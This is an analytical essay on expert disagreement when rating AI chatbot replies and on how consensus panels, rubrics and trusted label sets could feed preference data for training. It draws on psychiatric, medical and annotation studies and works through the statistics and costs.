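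Psychiatrists disagreed about all ten topics, and somewhat more about the most dangerous ones. To compare topics, the researchers calculated the average distance of the three scores from their mean. Scores of 4, 4 and 5 give 0.44, and scores of 3, 4 and 5 give 0.67. The figure was highest for replies about hallucinations (0.602), followed by suicidal thoughts (0.598), self-harm (0.566) and delusions (0.564). It was lowest for attention deficit disorder (0.461). The paper's abstract puts suicide and self-harm first, which doesn't match these figures. The gap between suicide and attention deficit disorder was statistically significant, but it is only 0.14 points on a five-point scale, and the two topics are near opposite ends of the list.

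Disagreement also varied by chatbot. On boundaries, the average distance was 0.92 for GPT-5's replies and 0.76 for Grok-4's, the next highest. A developer who measures agreement on one model's replies can't assume it will be the same for another's.

### What the low coefficients measure

Some of the low ICCs probably reflect how similar the replies were more than how much the psychiatrists disagreed. On the two harm factors, the averages ranged from 3.9 to 4.8 out of 5, so most replies scored near the safe end, and the ICC falls when the items being rated hardly differ.

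The raters' different averages also lower the coefficients. Suppose one rater gives four replies 4, 5, 4 and 5, and another gives them 2, 3, 2 and 3. The second rater always scores two points lower, but they agree completely about which replies are better. Alpha, calculated from squared differences, is still −0.40, because their two scores for the same reply are further apart on average than two scores drawn at random from the whole set.

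Jafari and colleagues interpret the negative alpha for boundaries differently, as a sign that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others systematically scored low. The ICC for the same factor contradicts this because it was low but above zero, which can happen only if the psychiatrists' scores tended, on average, to rise and fall together. The published averages and score counts suggest that roughly two thirds of the variation in boundary scores came from differences between the psychiatrists' average scores. Without those differences, the ICC would be between 0.2 and 0.3, which is still poor.

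A constant offset matters much less for preference data, because taking two points off every reply does not change which of two replies a strict psychiatrist prefers. The study did not collect such preferences, but its dataset is public and the four chatbots seem to have answered the same 90 messages. Other researchers could check whether the psychiatrists at least ranked the four replies to each message similarly.

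### Why one psychiatrist gave almost every reply a 2

On boundaries, rater C gave 332 of the 360 replies (92%) a score of 2. Rater A gave scores of 3, 4 and 5. C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 replies that A scored 4.

In the interviews, C said she or he gave high scores only to replies that reminded users they were talking to an AI and not a professional, because a chatbot can't determine how isolated its users are or whom else they might consult. A required only that a reply suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the two hold different values about the proper role of AI, and that both positions are defensible in psychiatry.

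The wording of the scale also made this split more likely. The description of a 2 begins with "No disclaimer" and then mentions overstepping into diagnosis or treatment. A 4 requires a clear statement of the chatbot's role and a recommendation of professional care where needed. No score describes a reply that recommends a therapist, diagnoses nothing and never mentions being an AI. A rater who looks for the disclaimer will choose 2, and one who looks for the referral may well choose 4.

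A developer could separate the two requirements. A and C should almost always agree on whether a reply says that it comes from an AI, because that is a question of fact. Whether every reply ought to say so is a policy question that the developer can settle with a rule, and both psychiatrists can then apply the rule even though one of them will think it wrong. The boundaries scores therefore do contain a real difference of standards, but it concerns one sentence in a reply and affected hundreds of scores because the scale was unclear.

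Jafari and colleagues also report that scores for empathy and boundaries correlated at 0.90 for psychiatrist B, 0.40 for A and 0.05 for C. They infer that the psychiatrists had different ideas of how the two factors relate. C's correlation is weak evidence for that, because a score that hardly changes tends to correlate weakly with everything. B's correlation suggests that B may have formed one overall impression and used it for both factors.

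### Which way the harm scales run

The paper describes the two harm scales inconsistently. In the scale descriptions, 5 is the safest score, meaning no foreseeable harm and no likelihood that a user would act on anything harmful. In the results, however, the researchers treat higher scores as more harm. They note that C gave the lowest scores on empathy and boundaries and the highest on harm, and conclude that C saw the replies as less helpful and more dangerous than the others did.

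The scale descriptions are almost certainly right, because the psychiatrists had them on screen as they scored. If 5 meant the most harm, A's average severity score of 4.32 would mean that A thought the typical reply could cause grave injury. That would contradict the researchers' description of A as the most lenient rater, who passed most replies that did no active harm. C's averages of 4.73 and 4.78 therefore mean that C considered the replies safer than A or B did.

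This changes the account of C's views. C may have thought that most replies were harmless but failed to explain what a chatbot is, and these two views are compatible. The researchers used the harm scores as evidence that C was consistently stricter, but when read correctly, the scores are evidence against that.

### Would another round have helped?

Jafari and colleagues give three reasons for doubting that adjudication would help. The psychiatrists had already calibrated, and longer discussion might have made them conform instead of judging independently. They disagreed because their clinical philosophies differed, so somebody would have to abandon theirs to reach agreement. Finally, B said that in psychiatry "there's no blood test for a good response," whereas adjudication assumes that there is a correct answer to find.

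The first reason is serious because people who see one another's votes often drift towards the majority. But the psychiatrists discussed only practice replies and never met to review the replies they had scored differently, so the study didn't test adjudication. C was surprised at how few replies contained the reminder about being an AI. In a meeting after the first round of scoring, C would probably have said so within minutes, and A could have explained why that didn't matter.

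The second and third reasons apply to procedures that must end in agreement, but a RAND/UCLA panel can return the verdict "uncertain". Some parts of these judgments also have a correct answer. A panel can check whether a reply encourages someone to stop taking a medicine abruptly, or whether it gives a crisis line's number. Some of the disagreement about tone may come from missing context. B described having to imagine who would receive each reply, and added that another psychiatrist might imagine someone else. A panel could deal with that by describing the user.

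The researchers attribute the scores to three orientations. Psychiatrist A put safety first, B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and C emphasised culture. Because only one psychiatrist represented each orientation, the study can't separate the orientation from that person's habits. Two psychiatrists who both put safety first might differ as much as A and C did. The psychiatrists also scored each reply only once, so the study doesn't show how consistent each of them was. They explained their standards after scoring, and people tend to describe their past choices as more principled than they were.

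Jafari and colleagues call their result an "existence proof" and ask for replication with other panels. They acknowledge as a limitation that further calibration might reduce the differences between the psychiatrists, which is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that better calibration could not resolve the disagreement. The study shows that experts can disagree widely after a careful briefing, and that at least one of their disputes was about values. It is unknown how much of the other disagreement would remain after a second round.

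The same psychiatrists could test whether their disagreement is irreducible. They could see one another's scores and reasons for the contested replies and then rescore those replies in private, while a comparison group rescored them without any exchange. If C and A still differed on boundaries after the scale had been split in two, the case for an irreducible difference would be much stronger.

### Can experts say what their standards are?

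A second round depends on experts being able to state the reasons that actually drive their scores. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, offer some evidence that they often can't. Nine experts, three language researchers and six from the IT industry, scored AI-written business proposals on qualities such as technical soundness, originality and market size. The team then asked the experts how they had decided, and tried to make a small AI model reproduce each expert's scores.

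One version of the model received only the expert's professional background. Adding the expert's own account of their criteria raised accuracy for one expert, made no difference for another and lowered it for seven, in one case by 13 percentage points. Adding worked examples of the expert's reasoning didn't help either.

Lin and colleagues suggest that expert judgment is partly tacit. They also point out that the experts wrote down their criteria after scoring, so the criteria may be rationalisations. A third explanation is that the model was poor at using the information. It was a 2024 model with 8 billion parameters, and the researchers inserted the criteria with a technique mainly used to correct single facts in a model's memory. No method they tried matched any expert's exact score even half the time. The experiment therefore gives reason not to take experts' stated criteria at face value,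 but it does not prove that those criteria are wrong.

The researchers also had experts score some proposals again after about three months. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, while 25% fell by one point and 37.5% rose by one. The paper doesn't give the number of scores, and these percentages could come from as few as eight, so the exact figures mean little. Still, they are a reason to ask the psychiatrists the same question again before concluding that their differences are permanent.

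Better evidence that experts value different things comes from medical notes. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026), two clinicians separately wrote a weighted list of criteria for each of 823 patient encounters. The researchers accepted a list only if an AI scorer, using that list, consistently scored the clinician's favourite note above their least favourite. Each list therefore captured at least part of the clinician's judgment, and the same AI scorer applied them all.

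Even so, rankings of the same ten notes based on different clinicians' lists agreed only moderately. In the later experiments, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.38 to 0.43, which means that, ignoring ties, two lists put about 70% of pairs of notes in the same order, compared with the 50% expected by chance. No clinician applied the criteria, so carelessness in applying them can't explain the disagreement. But by then most notes scored close to the maximum, so many of the differences in rank were between notes that were nearly equally good.

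### Missing context and medical uncertainty

HealthBench, a test of medical chatbots that OpenAI built with 262 physicians, shows expert disagreement on a much larger scale. Physicians, usually two per case, marked whether a chatbot's response met a particular criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of 29,511 cases.

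Corrected for chance, the physicians' agreement was a little under 0.4. Their raw agreement looks far better than the psychiatrists' record, but 77% of all the marks were "met", and two physicians assigning marks at random in that proportion would agree about 65% of the time.

Their disagreement had a different pattern, though. Differences in strictness between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in marks. A narrow yes-or-no criterion probably leaves less room for personal strictness than a five-point scale for "boundaries", although the two studies differ in too many ways to prove it. Borgohain and Mariathas found that 81.8% of the variation came from neither the physician nor the criterion. They treat this remainder as noise in the physicians' judgments, but it also includes real differences between good and bad responses.

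In a separate group process, physicians had recorded the reasons for uncertainty in some of the conversations. When a user's message was ambiguous or lacked important information, the odds that physicians would disagree about the response were 2.55 times as high as when nothing was uncertain. When medicine itself had no clear answer, the odds were almost the same as when nothing was uncertain (1.01 times). Physicians can apparently agree that a response deals well with an unsettled question, but they have trouble agreeing when they don't know enough about the patient.

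This supports describing the patient in detail before anyone rates, as guideline panels do. That detail won't remove most disagreement, since the missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Conversations that lack context may also be harder to judge for other reasons.

### What recent tests call consensus

Several recent tests of medical chatbots use labels or criteria described as an expert consensus. The procedures for producing them vary widely, and most have little in common with a Delphi study or a guideline panel.

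HealthBench has a version restricted to 34 "consensus criteria". Ismail, Chen and Merali (2026), in *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models*, describe these as high-impact criteria that more than one physician validated. Physicians agreed on what to look for in a response, but when they applied these criteria, they split on whether a given response met them in 22.5% of cases. Neither Ismail and colleagues nor Borgohain and Mariathas mention anonymous rounds or an exchange of reasons in describing how the physicians chose the criteria.

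*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) came closest to collecting votes and settling the difficult cases afterwards. Six clinicians, some of them trainees, judged 151 conversations between a chatbot and a simulated patient, with at least three rating each conversation independently. The researchers took the most common answer to each question. The principal investigator and a research associate then reviewed ties and discrepancies against the conversation and the scoring rules, and made the final decision on those items. The clinicians never saw one another's reasons.

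*MedDialogRubrics* (Gong, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well chatbots question patients. An AI system drafted the criteria, such as questions that a doctor must ask. Three experts then voted in parallel to keep or delete each criterion, and could suggest rewording. A criterion stayed if a majority, at least two of the three, voted to keep it. The researchers then merged similar criteria and worked in the suggestions, but they don't describe a second vote on the new wording. Users of the test can't tell whether the third expert supported a criterion or thought it dangerous.

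In *ClinConsensus*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) use the word "consensus" for a bank of 73 general criteria, which they compiled from existing measures, expert interviews and published research. Physicians consulted the bank as they wrote 30 criteria for each of 2,500 Chinese medical cases. Another physician reviewed each case, and for most cases the author could revise up to three times before the organisers dropped the case. The paper doesn't describe a vote on the 73 criteria or a threshold for including a criterion.

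In other tests, one expert makes the final decision. For *PanCanBench* (Zhao, Damle and colleagues, 2026), two cancer doctors in specialist training separately wrote criteria for each question about pancreatic cancer. An AI model merged the two lists, keeping criteria that only one doctor had included, and a third doctor decided which criteria stayed and how many points each was worth. Ismail and colleagues use the word "consensus" most loosely. They had just one other clinician review each list of criteria, and they describe this as turning one expert's opinion into "specialty consensus".

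| Procedure | Anonymity | Rounds | Exchange of reasons | Rule for agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Members don't know who gave which answer | Two or more | Everyone sees a summary and comments | Fixed in advance |
| RAND/UCLA panel | Private ratings, open discussion | Two | Meeting between rounds | Fixed in advance |
| *K-Bench* | Independent ratings | One | None between clinicians | Most common answer, then staff review |
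| *MedDialogRubrics* | Parallel votes | One | Comments used for rewording | Two votes of three |
| *ClinConsensus* | None described | Up to three revisions for most cases | From reviewer to author | Reviewer's approval |
| *PanCanBench* | Authors work separately | One, then a final review | None between authors | Third doctor decides |

These shortcuts are all legitimate. A second reader catches mistakes with little extra work, and a two-thirds rule is easy to understand. But they all skip the step in which experts learn why a colleague disagreed and then judge again, so readers can infer much less from "consensus" here than they could in a clinical guideline.

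### How the label affects the results

The word "consensus" can also make an AI judge look better than it is. Vowels and colleagues found that two clinicians gave the same answer 89.4% of the time, while an AI judge matched the consensus 94.2% of the time. They conclude that the judge was more consistent with the clinicians' standard than the clinicians were with each other.

The judge's agreement with the consensus isn't comparable to the clinicians' agreement with each other, because a consensus removes some of the errors that individual clinicians make. Suppose three clinicians are each right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and their errors are independent. Any two of them will agree 82% of the time, but a fourth, equally accurate clinician will match the majority of the three 88% of the time. A fair test would compare both the judge and each clinician with the consensus of the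 other clinicians.

Agreement in *K-Bench* also depended heavily on the question. Clinicians agreed 98.2% of the time on items about the chatbot's clinical judgment, which chatbots nearly always passed. They agreed only 65.7% of the time on how severe a user's suicide risk was, the lowest figure among the four types of risk. This fits the psychiatrists' trouble with replies about suicide. The self-harm result doesn't fit, because clinicians agreed on its severity 83.9% of the time, the highest of the four. However, the clinicians were judging the user's risk, while the psychiatrists were judging the reply.

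*ClinConsensus* shows that criteria can pass expert review without describing what experts do. To find a sensible pass mark, Zheng and colleagues asked physicians from leading Chinese hospitals to answer 285 of the cases. A separate group of physicians judged that these answers met only 34% of the criteria, or about 10 of the 30 for each case. The best chatbot met 52%, but an AI judge graded it, so the two figures are only roughly comparable.

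The physicians may have written briefly because they were busy, or the lists may include many criteria that a good answer doesn't need to meet. If the lists do include such criteria, a chatbot trained on them will learn to write long, exhaustive answers. A Delphi panel could instead have been asked, for each criterion, whether an answer that doesn't meet it is unacceptable, and dropped the criteria for which most members said no.

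Agreement on how to apply the criteria was reasonable but uneven. Two groups of physicians graded the same responses from 11 chatbots. Their agreement ranged from 0.71 to 0.84 depending on the chatbot, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and random marks give about 0.5. Agreement was lowest for plausible answers that left something implicit, such as when to seek emergency help. Graders still need judgment to apply written criteria, even when specialists write them for a single disease. In *PanCanBench*, two of the cancer doctors graded the same answers with a kappa of 0.52.

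### Has anyone run a full panel on training data?

No study appears to have run preference data through a complete Delphi or nominal group process and then trained a model on the result, although one could exist under another name. The nearest example is *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies* (2026), in which senior software engineers used a three-round Delphi to rank pieces of code by how easy they were to understand. After each round, the engineers received anonymous summaries of the group's answers, considered their disagreements and revised their rankings.

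The process produced a stable ranking, which the researchers used as a stand-in for the truth, though stability doesn't show that the ranking was right. The work shows that experts can carry out a real Delphi on the kind of comparison that preference data contain. But the researchers used the ranking to test other measures of readability, not to train a model.

Developers of expert preference data usually settle for checks by individual experts. *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills* (2025) describes PsyCoPref, a set of paired replies to therapy clients that the researchers used to train reward models. Two experts independently judged a random sample of 200 pairs. One agreed with the dataset's label on 184 pairs and the other on 170. They agreed with each other on 87% of the pairs.

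If the experts always had to pick one of the two replies, these figures imply that they chose differently on 26 pairs and that both rejected the dataset's label on another 10. Both groups lower the published agreement rates, which don't distinguish between them. The 10 labels are probably mistakes that the researchers could correct without discussion, but the two experts would have had something to discuss on the other 26 pairs.

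## Where a panel could fit in the training process

A developer could use a panel to settle individual disputed items, write the rules that raters follow, or label a small trusted set for tuning and checking everything else.

| Panel's task | What goes in | What comes out | How it reaches training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settle disputed items | Response pairs with conflicting labels | A label for each pair, or "unresolved" | The labels join the preference data |
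| Write or revise rules | Draft rules and disputed examples | A rulebook, scored criteria or written principles | Human or AI raters apply the rules to every item |
| Build a trusted set | A few hundred or thousand varied items | Carefully checked labels | The developer uses them to choose and correct reward models and AI raters |

### Settling disputed items

Panel members judge each pair of answers on their own, exchange reasons and judge again. The consensus rule then gives a verdict of A, B, a tie or "unresolved". A verdict of A or B replaces the ordinary raters' label. The developer can leave out ties and unresolved pairs, or keep them with a soft label, which records the share of people who chose each answer.

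Having a panel judge individual pairs is an inefficient use of experts, since each verdict changes only one pair. Suppose a panel rejects a response because it recommends two medicines that are dangerous together. The preference data show only that the other response won, and the reward model has to be trained on many similar cases to pick up the reason. If the panel had written a rule about dangerous combinations, raters could have applied it to every medical answer in the dataset.

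### Writing the rules

Human raters can consult a panel's rulebook as they compare responses. An AI rater can apply the same rules by choosing which of two responses follows them better, and its choices become preference data. A model can also score each response against a list of criteria, and the total score can serve directly as the reward.

Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, show how criteria become a number. An AI judge marks each criterion "yes", "part" or "no", worth 1, 0.5 and 0:

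rubric score = sum of (weight × mark) / sum of weights

Experts could do more good by setting the weights of scoring criteria than by marking responses one at a time. Suppose the criteria for a question about painkillers are a warning about a dangerous combination (weight 5), advice on when to see a doctor (3) and plain language (2). A response that gives the warning, partly covers when to see a doctor and is full of jargon scores (5 + 1.5 + 0) / 10 = 0.65. A response that omits the warning but fully meets the other two criteria scores 0.50. If the weights were 2, 3 and 5, the scores would be 0.35 and 0.80, and training would favour the response without the warning.

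Weng and colleagues combine criteria with a score for overall quality, and use code to check requirements such as length. Training on the combined reward raised four models' average scores on five benchmarks by 4.7 to 8.7 points. The experiment shows that criteria can work as a reward, but an AI model wrote them, so it doesn't show that a panel would write better ones.

The rules also have to distinguish omissions from errors. If the only scores are "yes" and "no", an answer that leaves out a dose scores the same as one that gives the wrong dose. In *ConRub-Med*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026) gave 1 point for correct content, 0 for missing content and −1 for wrong content. This raised a small model's score on HealthBench-Hard, a difficult version of OpenAI's medical test, from 32.7 to 36.4, though they trained each version only once.

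Experts who agree on a criterion may still apply it differently. *RubricsTree* (2026) describes HealthBench's consensus criteria as unambiguous and therefore well suited to reinforcement learning, although the physicians who applied them often disagreed.

OpenAI already uses written guides for sensitive conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* estimates that replies now fall short of these guides 65% to 80% less often. According to The Star's *How OpenAI is making ChatGPT safer space for mental health conversations* (2025), the experts who rated the outputs agreed with one another 71–77% of the time. The estimated improvement measures compliance with OpenAI's own guides, so it would be just as large if a guide were wrong.

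### Building a trusted set

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, used a small set of human-checked response pairs to guide AI models in labelling many more. The human checkers followed a strict protocol that required a search engine for factual claims. The researchers trained a reward model on the AI labels and tested it on the human-checked pairs. For each pair the model got wrong, they retrieved up to eight similar pairs for the AI models to label, with human-checked examples as a guide. After eight rounds and about a million pairs, they used the resulting reward model to help filter a far larger collection, and ended up with 26 million pairs.

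A panel's labels would have the most influence in a human-checked set like that of Liu and colleagues, who didn't use a panel. One label in such a set can shape the AI labels of many similar pairs, so a mistake can spread widely. This is a good reason to have several experts check each label.

The set of trusted labels needn't be large. If an AI rater matches 80% of 500 labels, the margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points, and with 100 labels it is about 8. The set should include difficult items. If the developer keeps only items the panel agreed on immediately, the AI rater will look better than it is.

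For *HelpBench* (2026), a test of advice on privacy, safety and security, one researcher scored a response to each question and discussed the scores with a second researcher until they agreed. They then reworded the instructions for an AI rater until its scores stopped getting closer to theirs. The AI's scores had a correlation with theirs of 0.96 for factual criteria but 0.78 for how the advice was delivered. Developers who tune an AI rater this way should test it on a second set of trusted scores, because the new wording may fit only the first.

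A trusted set can also help a developer choose how to combine AI judges' votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* describes a selector that uses 100 human-labelled examples to choose between a plain majority and rules that account for mistakes the judges share. On eight collections of factual claims, it chose the plain majority every time, so the trusted set confirmed the simple method but didn't improve the labels.

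### Sorting disputes before they reach the panel

Of the four sources of disagreement, unclear criteria are the best use of a panel's time. A developer could sort the disputed items like this:

1. **Recheck for slips.** The same raters judge the pair again a few days later, mixed in with other items and without seeing their first answers. If the raters who gave the same answer twice agree with one another, the developer keeps that answer.
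2. **Supply missing context.** If raters explain that the better answer depends on who is asking, as with the question about coffee, the developer describes the user and collects new judgments.
3. **Send unclear criteria to a panel.** If raters pictured the same user but read an instruction differently, the panel rewrites the instruction. Ordinary raters then judge the affected items again.
4. **Record differences of standards.** If raters understand the rule in the same way and still disagree, the developer keeps the votes and reasons without forcing agreement.

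The recheck has to include everyone who judged the pair. If the developer asks only the dissenters to look again, every random change of mind will favour the majority. For example, if three raters split two to one and each would change their answer at random 20% of the time, rechecking only the dissenter would produce a unanimous label for 20% of such pairs without improving anyone's judgment.

A recheck also won't help raters who lack the relevant knowledge. Someone who doesn't know that two medicines are dangerous together will miss the danger both times. If any rater gives a checkable reason, somebody should check it before the item goes further, even when all the other raters disagree.

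Disagreement caused by an unclear criterion is hardest to tell apart from disagreement over standards. One possible test is to show raters two clear versions of the rule and ask whether they could accept either. If they only want to know which version applies, the criterion was unclear. If some think one version would make the chatbot worse, they disagree over standards, and a panel that chooses that version has overruled them, which the developer should record. The psychiatrists who differed over whether every reply should say that it comes from an AI probably disagreed over standards.

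### Judgment Sieve

Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, tested whether matching the remedy to the source works. Online workers rated the similarity of 50 pairs of words and the toxicity of 50 comments. They marked ranges instead of single points, and the average width measured ambiguity. To measure disagreement, the researchers compared how much the ranges overlapped with how much they would overlap if placed at random:

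disagreement = expected overlap − actual overlap

Suppose two workers each mark a range 0.2 wide on a scale from 0 to 1, so the expected overlap is 20%. If they mark 0.2–0.4 and 0.3–0.5, the actual overlap is 50% and disagreement is −0.3. If they mark 0.1–0.3 and 0.7–0.9, the ranges don't overlap and disagreement is +0.2. Ambiguity is the same in both cases.

New workers then rated the same items with either added context or added guidelines. The context was the parent comment for a comment and an example sentence for a word. The guidelines came from other workers, who discussed items in groups of two or three and proposed a general rule for each item rather than a label.

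| Remedy | Items | Reduction for word pairs | Reduction for comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Most ambiguous 10% | 21.4% in ambiguity | 25.7% in ambiguity |
| Guidelines from discussion | Most disputed 10% | 22.2% in disagreement | 11.2% in disagreement |

In each case, only the matching remedy produced a statistically significant reduction. On the most disputed word pairs, the guidelines also made individual workers less sure of their ratings, perhaps by giving them more to consider.

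Each 10% group contained only five items. Items with extreme scores also tend to get less extreme scores when new people rate them, even without a remedy, so the reductions are probably somewhat inflated. This alone wouldn't explain why the matching remedy did better, since new people rated the items under both remedies.

Applying one remedy to every item was less successful. Adding context to all the items reduced ambiguity but seemed to increase disagreement slightly, and adding guidelines had no significant effect. Some guidelines, such as "Statements about policies not people are not considered toxic," were too narrow to help with other items. When Chen and Zhang simulated giving each remedy only to the items that seemed to need it, average ambiguity and disagreement both fell, but not significantly. The study therefore supports matching remedies to items for the most extreme items, but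 not yet for a whole dataset.

### What a panel would cost

Suppose a developer has 10,000 comparisons, 3,000 of them disputed, and three experts spend two minutes each on every disputed pair. That takes 300 hours of expert time and, at an assumed $37.50 an hour, costs $11,250, or $3.75 a pair. If 37% of the disputes remain unresolved, as in the sleep study, 1,110 pairs still have no agreed label, and the total cost works out to about $5.95 for each of the 1,890 resolved pairs.

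Two minutes is optimistic for a discussion. The text chats in *Cicero* took about 225 seconds, which would raise the total to about $21,100. Many specialists also charge more. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) note in *Scalable Delphi* that experts in Delphi studies may charge several hundred dollars an hour. At $300 an hour and two minutes per pair, the total would be $90,000.

Sorting the disputes first can reduce these costs. If ordinary raters earn $15 an hour and take a minute per pair, three of them can recheck a pair for $0.75. The recheck saves money if it settles more than one in five disputes.

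Suppose the three experts instead decide on 100 rules, spending half an hour on each. This takes 150 hours and costs $5,625. Three ordinary raters then judge the 3,000 disputed pairs again under the new rules, for another $2,250. If this resolves 40% of the disputes, the developer gets 1,200 labels at $6.56 each, slightly more than the item-by-item panel's $5.95.

The rules have the advantage when the developer collects more data. Raters can apply them to a second batch of 10,000 similar comparisons at no extra expert cost. If the rules prevent another 1,200 disputes, the cost per settled dispute falls to $3.28, whereas the item-by-item panel would cost another $11,250. However, if most disputes are about taste, the rules will settle far fewer than 40% of them, or will settle them only by overruling people's preferences.

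### Using disagreement between models to find unclear rules

Experts need good examples to write rules from, and AI models can help find them. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, studied a project that classified what maths tutors say to students, such as giving a hint or asking for an explanation. Two education experts had spent six months developing a codebook, the written definitions and examples for 29 types of remark. The researchers went back to the first version and had six models from different companies use it to label 6,595 new remarks. They measured disagreement on each remark as

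disagreement = −sum of (p × log₂ p) / log₂ n

where p is the share of models that chose a given label and n is the number of models. The result is 0 if all six models agree, 0.39 if they split three against three, and 1 if each chooses a different label.

The researchers used the contested remarks to get the experts' help in three ways. In one, the experts edited a model's proposed changes to the codebook. In another, they answered a model's questions about unclear rules. In the third, they labelled 120 contested remarks, 60 each, and explained their choices without seeing the models' answers. A model then used the explanations to rewrite 24 entries. The researchers tested each codebook by having the six models apply it to 4,032 other remarks on which the experts had agreed.

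| Codebook | Time per expert | Accuracy of the models' labels |
|---|---|---|
| First version | – | 53.4% |
| Rewritten by a model alone | None | 53.1% |
| Experts edited a model's changes | 0.9 hours | 52.0–53.7% |
| Experts answered questions | 3.0 hours | 55.2–60.5% |
| Experts labelled cases and gave reasons | 2.8 hours | 64.9% |
| Experts' own final version | About 300 hours | 57.8% |

The 2.8 hours aren't really a substitute for the 300. The experts gave their explanations after finishing the six-month project, and the 300 hours included labelling thousands of remarks. The experts also all did the three tasks in the same order, with the explanations last, so practice may have helped.

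The final codebook was also at a disadvantage because people had written it and models had to apply it. A model's rewrite of it might have closed some of the gap, but the study didn't test one. The study also didn't have the experts explain randomly selected remarks, so their explanations might have produced the gain even without the models' help in choosing cases.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* provides some separate support for using models to find difficult cases. In the more reliable of the studies it covers, agreement between models and a human coder averaged about 0.89 on clear texts and 0.66 on texts that divided people. Models can therefore point to many of the rules that need attention, but they will miss a rule they all misread in the same way.

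The most useful finding for a panel is that judging cases and giving reasons helped far more than editing proposed text. Members could first individually label contested responses and explain their choices, then discuss their differences before anyone drafts a rule. The two experts in the study by He and colleagues did not discuss the 120 cases, so the study doesn't show how much discussion would add.

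### Models as panellists

He and colleagues also tested whether models could reproduce the experts' discussions. The two experts had initially disagreed on 336 of 825 remarks and later agreed on a label for each. The researchers gave each of two copies of GPT-4o one expert's original labels and had the copies debate for up to ten rounds. The copies reached the experts' agreed label 52.1% of the time, and 47.6% of the time when they also received personas based on the experts' doctoral theses.

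Some of the GPT-4o debates ended without agreement, and fewer than 60% of those that reached a label matched the experts. A coin flip between the experts' two original labels would have done about as well if the experts usually settled on one of them. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and current models might do considerably better.

More capable models don't necessarily make a more varied panel. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* describes three leading models from different companies that were right on about 92% of 400 response pairs. Their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. A mixed panel of eleven stronger and weaker models was equivalent to 3.8, but its majority was right slightly less often than the three leading models' majority (91.5% against 93.3%). In one of Kohli's tests, the best single model was right 84.2% of the time and the panel of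 nine only 77.7%.

Giving one model several personas adds little variety to its answers. Lorenz and Fritz ran Delphi studies with models as both panellists and organisers. In one study of cybersecurity risks, different personas on the same model gave first-round estimates that differed by 2.4 percentage points, while different models with the same persona differed by 4.8. After feedback, the difference fell to 0.5 points between personas but only to 4.4 between models. A narrow range of answers from one model's personas is therefore poor evidence that the estimate is certain.

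Such panels can still be accurate when an estimate has a checkable answer. Lorenz and Fritz asked them to predict how often an AI system would succeed at cybersecurity tasks, given other systems' results. Panels based on two leading models were off by about 4.5 to 6 percentage points on average. Each panel answered only once, so the results show that the models estimate well but don't show whether Delphi rounds would improve their answers.

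The Delphi studies also exposed a badly worded question about ransom payments. Most of the model panellists misinterpreted whether it meant the average over all successful attacks or only those where the victim paid. The error was visible in their written reasoning, and clearer wording brought their estimates much closer to those of human experts. A developer could test draft rules on models in the same way before convening a human panel, since a three-round Delphi study with people typically takes three to four months.

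Debate may also improve on a vote among models. In *TRAE* (2026), a study of labelling text about companies' environmental and social records, a debate followed by a judge model's decision matched expert labels on items where models were uncertain more often than a majority vote did, in every setting tested. But in *Completing Missing Annotation* (2026), which used debating models to judge search results, people resolved the remaining uncertain cases more accurately than a model did.

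Models can both draft criteria and apply them. For each medical question, Zhu and colleagues had three models propose criteria independently and kept only those that all three supported. Training on these criteria produced a HealthBench-Hard score of 32.7, compared with 23.6 to 26.0 for criteria from a single model. However, the trained model's score on an instruction-following test fell from 87 to 45, while training on single-model criteria kept it above 80. Later changes to the training method raised the score of 45 to 75.

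Requiring unanimity can also remove the most valuable criterion. If only one of the three models generates a criterion requiring a warning about the two medicines, that criterion is left out of the reward. A human panel with limited time could start with the criteria that only one model generated.

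## What a consensus label hides and how to keep it visible

Developers usually train only on the answer that a vote, a latent-label model or a panel produces. That does no harm if everyone who disagreed had misread the item. But if some raters had a good reason to disagree, nobody who later inspects the training data can tell that they did.

### The size of the majority

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the score gap that best fits a split vote is the logarithm of the odds:

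score gap = ln(share who prefer A / share who prefer B)

If 60% of raters prefer the short answer about the necklace, the gap is ln(0.60 / 0.40), or 0.41. If 95% prefer an answer that warns about two dangerous medicines over one that doesn't, the gap is 2.94, about seven times as large. When a developer keeps only the winner, each pair enters the data as one win and no losses. The reward model can then learn only from similar pairs, such as other questions on which the long answer won, that the necklace pair was close.

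Zhang and colleagues tested how well reward models distinguish pairs of answers on which raters strongly disagreed from pairs on which they agreed. They measured how often a model gave the contested pair a smaller score gap than the agreed pair. Random guessing would do this 50% of the time. Models trained on combined labels did so 46–49% of the time, and models trained on every individual vote did so 44–49% of the time. A chatbot trained on such scores gets about as much reward for taking the winning side of a dispute as for giving an answer that nearly everyone prefers.

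AI judges have a similar problem. In MultiPref, the judge that Zhang and colleagues tested picked a winner about as often in contested pairs (73.8%) as in agreed ones (73.1%). In HelpSteer2, it picked a winner somewhat less often in contested pairs (57.3% against 64.6%). This affects test results as well as training. The researchers found the 50 prompts most likely to divide raters in WildBench, a chatbot test built from real users' requests. In 21 of them, the dispute was about whether to comply or refuse, and the test's AI judge preferred the complying response every time. A developer whose model refuses whenever some users see a danger would lose on all 21.

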